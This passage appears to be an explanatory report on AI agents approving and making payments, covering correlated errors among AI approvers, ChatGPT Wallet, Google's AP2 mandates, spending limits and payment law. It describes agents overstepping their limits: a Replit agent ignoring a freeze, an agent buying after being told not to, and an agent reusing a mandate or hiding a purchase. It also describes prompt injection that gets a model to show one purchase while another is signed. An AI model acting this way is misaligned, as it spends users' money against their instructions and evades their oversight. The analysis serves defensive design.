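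P(both wrongly approve) = q² + r × q × (1 − q)

With *q* at 0.2 and *r* at 0.56, two such approvers would let through 0.04 + 0.56 × 0.16, or about 13%, of bad payments, more than three times as many as two independent ones.

The correlation between these leading models and smaller, openly available ones was much lower, about 0.07. With the same error rates, the figure would fall to 5.1%. But the smaller models were right only about 66% of the time, so a company that used one as its second approver would get a more independent check at the expense of accuracy. On one test, a mixed panel of eleven models had more effective votes than the three leading models alone, but its majority was right slightly less often (91.5% against 93.3%). The mixed panel did better on a harder test.

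AI models' forecasting errors are also correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from three companies answered 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. Some of this correlation may come from events that nobody expected.

Taking a majority vote does little to solve the problem of approvers failing together. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. This suggests sending a payment request to a person whenever any model on a panel objects. That would catch more bad payments than a majority vote, but with 15 models it would probably also delay many good ones.

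None of these studies tested models on approving payments. Correlations could be lower when the approver can look up facts, such as whether an account number matches a contract, or higher when a forger writes a document to fool AI systems.

### Whether to let an AI system approve payments

The best argument for AI approvers is that they can handle high volume. A supervisor who faces 1,000 payments a day will get tired, while an AI approver can check the last payment as carefully as the first. In Anthropic's coding study, the classifier caught far more of the dangerous commands than people did. If a company would otherwise rely on an exhausted supervisor, it should probably use an AI approver for small, routine payments.

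However, Alqithami notes that a language model can give different answers to identical inputs. If an AI approver wrongly approves a particular bad payment 10% of the time, and the agent submits it five times, the chance of at least one approval could be as high as 41%. A refusal should therefore stand until a person has reviewed it.

The main argument against AI approvers is that they may be weakest on the mistakes the proposing agent makes. Suppose an agent gets 20 of 1,000 payments wrong. An AI approver that catches 90% of errors in tests should miss two of them. But if it shares the blind spot that caused ten of the errors, it will miss those ten and about one of the others, catching only about 45% of the agent's errors.

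A forged invoice that misleads the agent into paying may also mislead an AI approver that reads it. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, raise a related concern about a protocol in which an "evaluator agent" decides whether someone has delivered the agreed work, and so whether to release the payment. This allows trade in services whose quality can't be judged by a fixed rule, but anyone who compromises the evaluator can influence where the money goes.

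Giving the approver different information is probably more useful than giving it different instructions. In Kohli's tests, rewording the instructions hardly changed the number of effective votes, and asking the models to reason step by step reduced it slightly. An approver that reads the purchase order and the supplier's contract before seeing the agent's proposal may notice a forged invoice. Ordinary software can compare the account numbers, so the invoice's wording can't affect that check.

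Adding an AI approver can also make the human approver less effective. In Yan's experiment, people who knew that an AI reviewer had already filtered the requests refused slightly fewer of the bad ones. People may also fail to catch what an AI approver misses. In Anthropic's coding study, testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. The commands that were hard for the classifier seem to have been hard for people too.

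For payments that a company can't afford to lose, an AI approver should be able to refuse or to call in a person, but its approval should not replace a human signature. The company should test the approver on invented mistakes and on mistakes the proposing agent has made, collected from reconciliations and suppliers' complaints. If the approver catches 90% of the invented errors and half of the real ones, the company should use the lower figure to decide which payments the approver can approve alone.

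## Approving limits in advance instead of each payment

A company that doesn't want to rely on tired people or AI approvers can have a person approve a set of limits once. Software then allows any payment within those limits. This spares people the repeated prompts that make them careless, but nobody sees the payments before they happen.

### ChatGPT Wallet asks every time

On November 13, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its personal AI agents, called dots, buy things for US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro. Constantin (2026) describes the steps in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*. The user adds a card once, then reviews the items, total and card before each purchase and approves it with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan. The card network then issues a payment token, a stand-in for the card with its own number, security code and expiry date.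 Neither the agent nor the seller sees the real card details, and each approval creates a record of what the user allowed.

The dot therefore proposes each purchase and the user approves it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes the security check as a requirement for every purchase, so the user doesn't have to rely on the agent to ask for approval. A fingerprint proves that the right person was present, but they may still have missed an error in the order, such as an extra pair of shoes.

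Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's earlier checkout feature also made users explicitly agree to each step. Visa expects people to approve most agents' purchases at first, after a notification from the agent, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI currently asks users to approve each purchase, but it expects them to eventually "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" by setting spending limits, categories or time periods in advance (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*).

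### How AP2 records an approval

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, already describes how approval in advance could work. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, is turning it into a formal standard. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles and defines them.

| Role | Job | May a language model run it? |
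|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds the product, fills the basket and makes the purchase | Yes |
| Trusted surface | Shows the user what they are approving and obtains consent | No |
| Credential provider | Supplies the means of payment, as a digital wallet does | Yes |
| Merchant | Sells the goods | Yes |
| Merchant payment processor | Processes the payment for the merchant | Yes |

One company can play several or all of these roles. Whoever plays them, ordinary fixed code must carry out the checks the protocol requires.

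AP2 has two types of mandate, which are signed records of what the user has authorized. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and by what payment method, and goes to the credential provider and the payment processor. This split keeps the shopping list from companies that only need to process the payment.

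A closed mandate authorizes one exact purchase. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* uses the example of a pair of gold sneakers that costs $199. If the user is present, the purchase goes like this:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs a checkout that lists the sneakers and the price.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to the trusted surface.
3. The trusted surface shows them to the user, who approves with a fingerprint or similar check. It then signs both mandates with the user's key.
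4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and gives the agent a payment token.
5. The merchant checks the checkout mandate against the current basket, and the payment processor checks the payment mandate.
6. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

Both mandates contain a hash of the merchant's signed checkout, so raising the price after the user signs invalidates the approval, as it would in a Safe wallet.

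An open mandate sets limits instead. Before going to bed, the user might tell the agent to buy the sneakers when the price falls below $200. The agent restates the task as it understands it. The user then signs an open checkout mandate that names the sneakers and the shop, and an open payment mandate with a maximum of $200. Both contain the agent's public key, so nobody else can use them. When the price drops, the agent drafts closed mandates for the exact purchase and signs them with its own key.

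The merchant, credential provider and processor then have to verify that the user signed the open mandate, that the key named in it signed the closed one, and that the purchase meets every limit relevant to them. If they don't recognize a limit, they must treat it as failed. The user has approved only the limits, so the agent both proposes and approves any purchase within them.

### Why a language model must not run the approval screen

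AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions contained in text it reads, such as a product page. It therefore treats every language model, including the user's own shopping agent, as a potential attacker.

If a language model ran the approval screen, a malicious product page could manipulate the model into displaying "one shirt, $20" while passing a $200 mandate to be signed. The user's fingerprint and signature would be genuine, and every later check would succeed. Bybit's signers had the same problem when a false page showed them one transaction and their devices signed another. A model could also mislead the user without an attack, for example by summarizing "up to $200 per purchase" as "up to $200".

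Fixed code can show the same fields that the user's key will sign, and developers can test that it always does. The trusted surface can be part of the agent company's own app, as long as the agent can't access the signing key or use it without going through the screen. This is simple to build, but the user then relies on one company for both the proposal and the display.

The agent drafts the limits, so the trusted surface can't verify that they are sensible. If the user asks for running shoes and the agent drafts a mandate for hiking boots, the trusted surface will accurately show hiking boots. The user still has to read the mandate, but only once for the whole task.

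### Using the same open mandate twice

An agent with an open mandate for one pair of sneakers and a $200 limit could try to buy two pairs. It could sign one closed mandate for a pair at $199, then another for a second pair, and each purchase would be under the limit.

AP2 forbids this. After using an open mandate, the agent must not present it again unless it receives a receipt showing that the purchase was rejected. But the agent itself has to follow this rule, and the same specification treats the agent as a potential attacker. A manipulated agent might ignore the rule, just as the coding agent on Replit ignored its user's freeze.

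The documentation suggests a stronger arrangement, in which fixed code holds the agent's key and checks each closed mandate before signing it. The receipts also have to be protected from the language model, or it could invent a rejection. This should work if the agent's developer builds it properly, but a merchant can't verify that from the signature.

The companies that verify mandates could enforce the rule themselves, but AP2 only says that credential providers, card networks and processors *may* reject overlapping mandates. How much they could catch depends on what each one sees:

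- A merchant sees its own orders, so it can't detect that the agent used the same mandate at another shop.
- A credential provider sees every payment that uses its cards or accounts. Each closed mandate contains a hash of the open one behind it, so the provider can keep a list of used mandates and refuse repeats.
- If the mandate allows a card from one provider and a bank account from another, the agent could use each once, and neither provider would see a repeat.

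A user can close most of this gap by limiting the mandate to one card or account and choosing a credential provider that refuses repeats.

### A $200 limit that allows $4,000

Some open mandates are meant for repeated use. Suppose Ana lets the company's agent buy office supplies whenever they run low, with a limit of $200 per purchase but no limit on the total. The agent can then make 20 purchases of $200, spending $4,000, and keep buying without breaking any rule.

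AP2 offers other limits that Ana could add.

| Limits in the mandate | Most the agent can spend | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| $200 per purchase | No maximum | Any number of purchases from any seller |
| Also a $1,000 total | $1,000 | The agent pays a fraudster five times |
| Also a list of two approved shops | $1,000 | The agent buys unneeded or overpriced goods from those shops |
| Also an expiry on Friday | $1,000, all by Friday | The same mistakes, but only until Friday |

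With a limit of *c* per purchase, a total of *B* and at most *n* purchases before the mandate expires, the most the agent can spend is:

maximum = min(B, c × n)

Ana's $1,000 total matters only if the agent can make more than five purchases. If she replaced the total with a limit of one purchase a month for a year, the agent could spend up to $2,400, but no more than $200 in any month.

The list of shops gives the most protection against theft, because a stranger's account isn't on it. It would have stopped the transfer from Grok's wallet. The list protects less if one of the approved "shops" is a marketplace with thousands of sellers, since the payment may go to the marketplace whichever seller the agent picks.

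Ana could also list the exact products the agent may buy. That would stop it from buying a television at an approved shop, but she would have to update the list whenever the shop changed a product code. Even then, the agent could buy toner on the list when the cupboard was already full, because none of these limits depends on whether the company needs the goods.

The limit on total spending is also harder to enforce than the limit on each purchase. Checking a purchase only requires comparing its price with the limit, but checking the total requires a record of everything the agent has already spent. AP2 requires verifiers to track this, but if the agent uses two credential providers, each would see only part of the spending. The total limit also covers just one mandate, so an agent with five mandates of $1,000 each can spend $5,000. A simpler solution is to give the agent its own account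 with $1,000 in it. The bank then enforces the total without reading any mandates, as long as the account has no overdraft and isn't refilled automatically.

A mistake in setting a limit can make it ineffective. AP2 defines the limit per purchase in cents, so $200 is 20000, but its example of a total budget is 1000.00, apparently in dollars. A programmer who used cents for both would enter Ana's $1,000 total as 100000, and the software might then allow $100,000. The trusted surface should show both amounts in dollars so Ana has a chance to notice the extra zeros.

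AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, and its sample mandates last one hour. A short expiry matters because version 0.2 leaves the makers of agents and approval screens to decide how a user can cancel a mandate. If Ana can't reliably cancel her mandate on Wednesday, its Friday expiry may be the only thing that stops the agent.

### Who decides when to ask a person

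Limits divide purchases into those the agent can make alone and those that need a person's approval. Ana sets these limits when she signs the mandate, but other parties can also require her to approve a purchase.

In AP2, a merchant that isn't sure it can meet the user's request can require the user to confirm it. The documentation gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. Software can easily check the price, but version 0.2 has no limit for "near the main stage", so the mandate would need a list of acceptable seats or a new type of limit that the merchant's software understands. If the merchant can't tell whether row 20 is near enough, it can ask the user. But a merchant earns money when the sale goes through, so it may ask less often than the user would like.

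A credential provider can also demand direct approval if it can't check a limit, and the bank that issued the card can challenge a payment. Both can notice a stolen card or unusual spending more easily than the merchant can, but they know less about what the user wanted.

The agent could also decide when to ask a person for approval. A fixed rule can require approval for every purchase above $100 or from a new seller, but it will miss a $60 order for the wrong size. A language model might detect that the size differs from the user's last three orders. It could also detect an ambiguous request, which a fixed rule can't do.

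The drawback is that an agent may fail to ask the user when it is most mistaken. An agent that has confused two suppliers with similar names has no reason to think anything is wrong. An outsider who persuades an agent to make a bad purchase can also try to persuade it not to mention the purchase. In ChatGPT Wallet, by contrast, the payment can't go through until the user checks it, whatever the agent decides.

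Developers can test how well a model decides when to ask for confirmation by giving it some purchases that need confirmation and some that don't. A system card, a developer's published report on a model's tests, should give the results for both groups. A model that asks before every purchase never misses one that needs confirmation, but it produces the stream of prompts that limits were supposed to prevent. If a model asks about 95% of the purchases that need confirmation, it makes 50 of every 1,000 such purchases without asking.

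Fixed rules and a model's judgment can work together if the model can ask the user about more purchases but can't cancel a question the rules require. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 purchases, 20 of which the user doesn't want. A fixed rule sends the user 150 purchases for approval, including 12 of the bad ones. The model flags 60, including 10 bad ones, six of which the rule also sends. Together they send the user 16 of the 20 bad purchases. If the user refuses 60% of the bad purchases they see, they stop about 10, compared with seven under the rule alone and six with the model alone. The user has to answer at most 210 questions instead of 1,000.

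### Should approval of each purchase end?

In *Your AI agent has a wallet*, Wagman (2026), a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and the founder of Integria AI, argues that the practice of approving each purchase won't last and shouldn't. Wagman compares an agent that always has to ask to a faster checkout button, but also warns that "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge."

In Wagman's example, a family gives an agent $5,000 to plan a vacation. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that removes the checked bags. Every payment is within the budget, and every seller delivers what the agent ordered.

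Wagman wants mandates to record what the user cares about as well as how much they will spend. A mandate could include the trade-offs the user accepts and when the agent must ask first, such as before buying anything nonrefundable. AP2 lets developers add new types of limit, so a rule about refunds would work if sellers label their products in a form that software can read. A rule that a hotel must be close to the beach would also work if the user gave a distance. A rule for "a hotel the children will like" is much harder to write, and a payment processor is a poor judge of whether the agent followed it.

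The vacation example also supports keeping approval for large purchases. The trip involves perhaps three payments, and a parent who saw the flight dates before paying might well notice the wrong weekend. An agent that searches hundreds of flights and hotels still saves the family hours of work if it asks for approval three times. Wagman's argument is stronger for groceries and printer paper, because these purchases are frequent and inexpensive, and most can be returned if the agent makes a mistake. People are also likely to stop reading approval prompts for them. A sensible mandate would therefore cover small, refundable purchases and require a parent's approval for the flights.

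### Missing evidence

If an agent buys the wrong thing, the user has to show what they asked for. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), the researcher Aashis Luitel gives the example of someone who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The shop records an order from the user's account, the agent company records the instruction not to buy, and the payment service records the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction.

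This can happen because the user may have allowed the agent to make purchases at the shop weeks earlier. The shop receives a valid credential but has no way to know about today's instruction.

Luitel lists five things that would make agents accountable:

- a verifiable link between the user's account, the agent and the task
- limits for that particular task
- a verifiable link between the records of the different companies
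- a check before each action
- records that reveal later changes

For the shirt, the agent's company would turn the request into limits such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase", and the user would approve them before the agent began.

AP2 provides much of this for the purchase itself. A shop that followed it would refuse to sell the shirt without a checkout mandate, and a user who only wanted to look would not have signed one. But the agent might hold an open mandate for a different task. If the user had earlier let it buy clothes at that shop for up to $200, the agent could use that mandate for the shirt and pass the shop's checks, because AP2 lets the agent choose which mandate applies. The user's instruction not to buy would exist only in the agent company's records, so the user would depend on that company for evidence against it.

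Open mandates are also weaker evidence in a dispute than closed ones, even when signed. If an agent buys a shirt, a closed mandate shows that the user approved that shirt at that price, while an open one shows only that the user approved some limits and that the agent judged the shirt to be within them.

### Who pays under current law

Payment laws in the US and EU mostly deal with whether the customer authorized a payment and don't cover whether an agent made a good choice.

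In the US, federal law limits a consumer's liability for unauthorized use of a credit card to $50. Use is unauthorized only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder received no benefit. In the shirt example, the user could argue that they had forbidden the purchase. The card company could reply that the agent appeared to have authority because the user had connected it to the shop.

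Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers, and it may be harsher on someone who uses an agent. If a consumer gives another person a card and permission to use it, and that person spends more than the consumer allowed, the regulation's official commentary makes the consumer fully liable until they tell the bank that the person is no longer authorized. Regulators had relatives and co-workers in mind, and it is unsettled whether the same applies to an AI agent or the company behind it. If it does, a user whose agent ignored a $200 limit might have to pay for everything the agent spent.

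Companies usually have less protection. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs most business transfers in the US. Under it, a company generally bears the loss from an unauthorized transfer if its bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed on. If Ana and Ben's agent can complete that procedure alone, the company will probably struggle to recover money the agent sends without authorization.

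In the EU, the second Payment Services Directive requires a bank to refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day, unless it suspects the customer of fraud. The customer can lose up to €50 if someone used a lost or stolen card, or the full amount if the customer was grossly negligent. A record of the card being used is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorized the payment.

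The directive also generally requires online payments to have a strong identity check tied to a specific amount and payee. This fits a closed mandate well. An open mandate may allow a range of prices and several sellers, so the payment provider would have to rely on one of the exceptions or ask the user again.

One EU rule gives some protection to people who approve limits in advance. A customer who authorized a payment through a seller without knowing the exact amount has eight weeks to reclaim it if it was more than they could reasonably have expected. This could help a user who expected a hotel bill of €300 and received one for €900. It wouldn't help with a €199 purchase under a €200 limit, or with flights at the expected price on the wrong weekend.

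### The AI AGENT Act

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (S. 5051), a bill in the US Senate, would give agents duties towards their users. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on July 21, 2026, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027.

The bill would let people appoint agents to act for them on large online platforms, which would have to admit registered agents on fair terms. This would be a big change for some companies. Constantin reports that Amazon stops agents from buying on its site and that United Airlines plans to stop them from booking tickets.

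The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June (Warner, 2026), would bar an agent from acting against the user's "directions or reasonable expectations" and require it to show the care of an ordinarily prudent person. The agent would have to keep real-time records and show them to the user on request. It could pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's specific permission. Users could not sign these duties away in terms of service. The vacation agent that booked the wrong weekend would probably have breached these duties.

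That might not get the family its money back. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, points out that the bill as introduced doesn't settle how users, sellers, platforms and agent companies should share losses when an agent exceeds its authority. It also doesn't settle when an agent can legally commit its user to a purchase. The Federal Trade Commission could fine an agent company or remove it from the register, but in the June draft an agent's violations counted against the company only if they formed a pattern or practice, so one wrong booking might not count.

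The bill would also direct NIST to identify or develop standards for limited, revocable permissions and for records that others can audit. Luitel objects that the bill doesn't expressly require evidence connecting the user's request to the final purchase across every company involved.

Wagman suggests deciding in advance who bears losses, based on who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. When card companies introduced chip cards, they similarly made whichever party had not adopted the chip pay for certain kinds of fraud. Applied to agents, this test might give the following answers.

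| What went wrong | Who could probably have prevented it most cheaply |
|---|---|
| The agent bought a shirt after the user told it not to | The agent's company, which had the instruction |
| A payment went above the signed limit | The credential provider or processor that should have checked it |
| The seller sent different goods from those in its signed checkout | The seller |
| The user signed a $5,000 budget that did not rule out nonrefundable flights | The user, or the agent's company if its screen never mentioned refunds |

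Cases in the last row would cause the most disputes, because almost any instruction leaves something out. Wagman doubts that the companies writing payment standards will settle them, since each would prefer someone else to bear the loss. Wagman also warns about conflicts of interest. OpenAI takes no share of purchases for now, but an agent whose company earns money from sellers could favor those sellers while staying within every limit the user signed.
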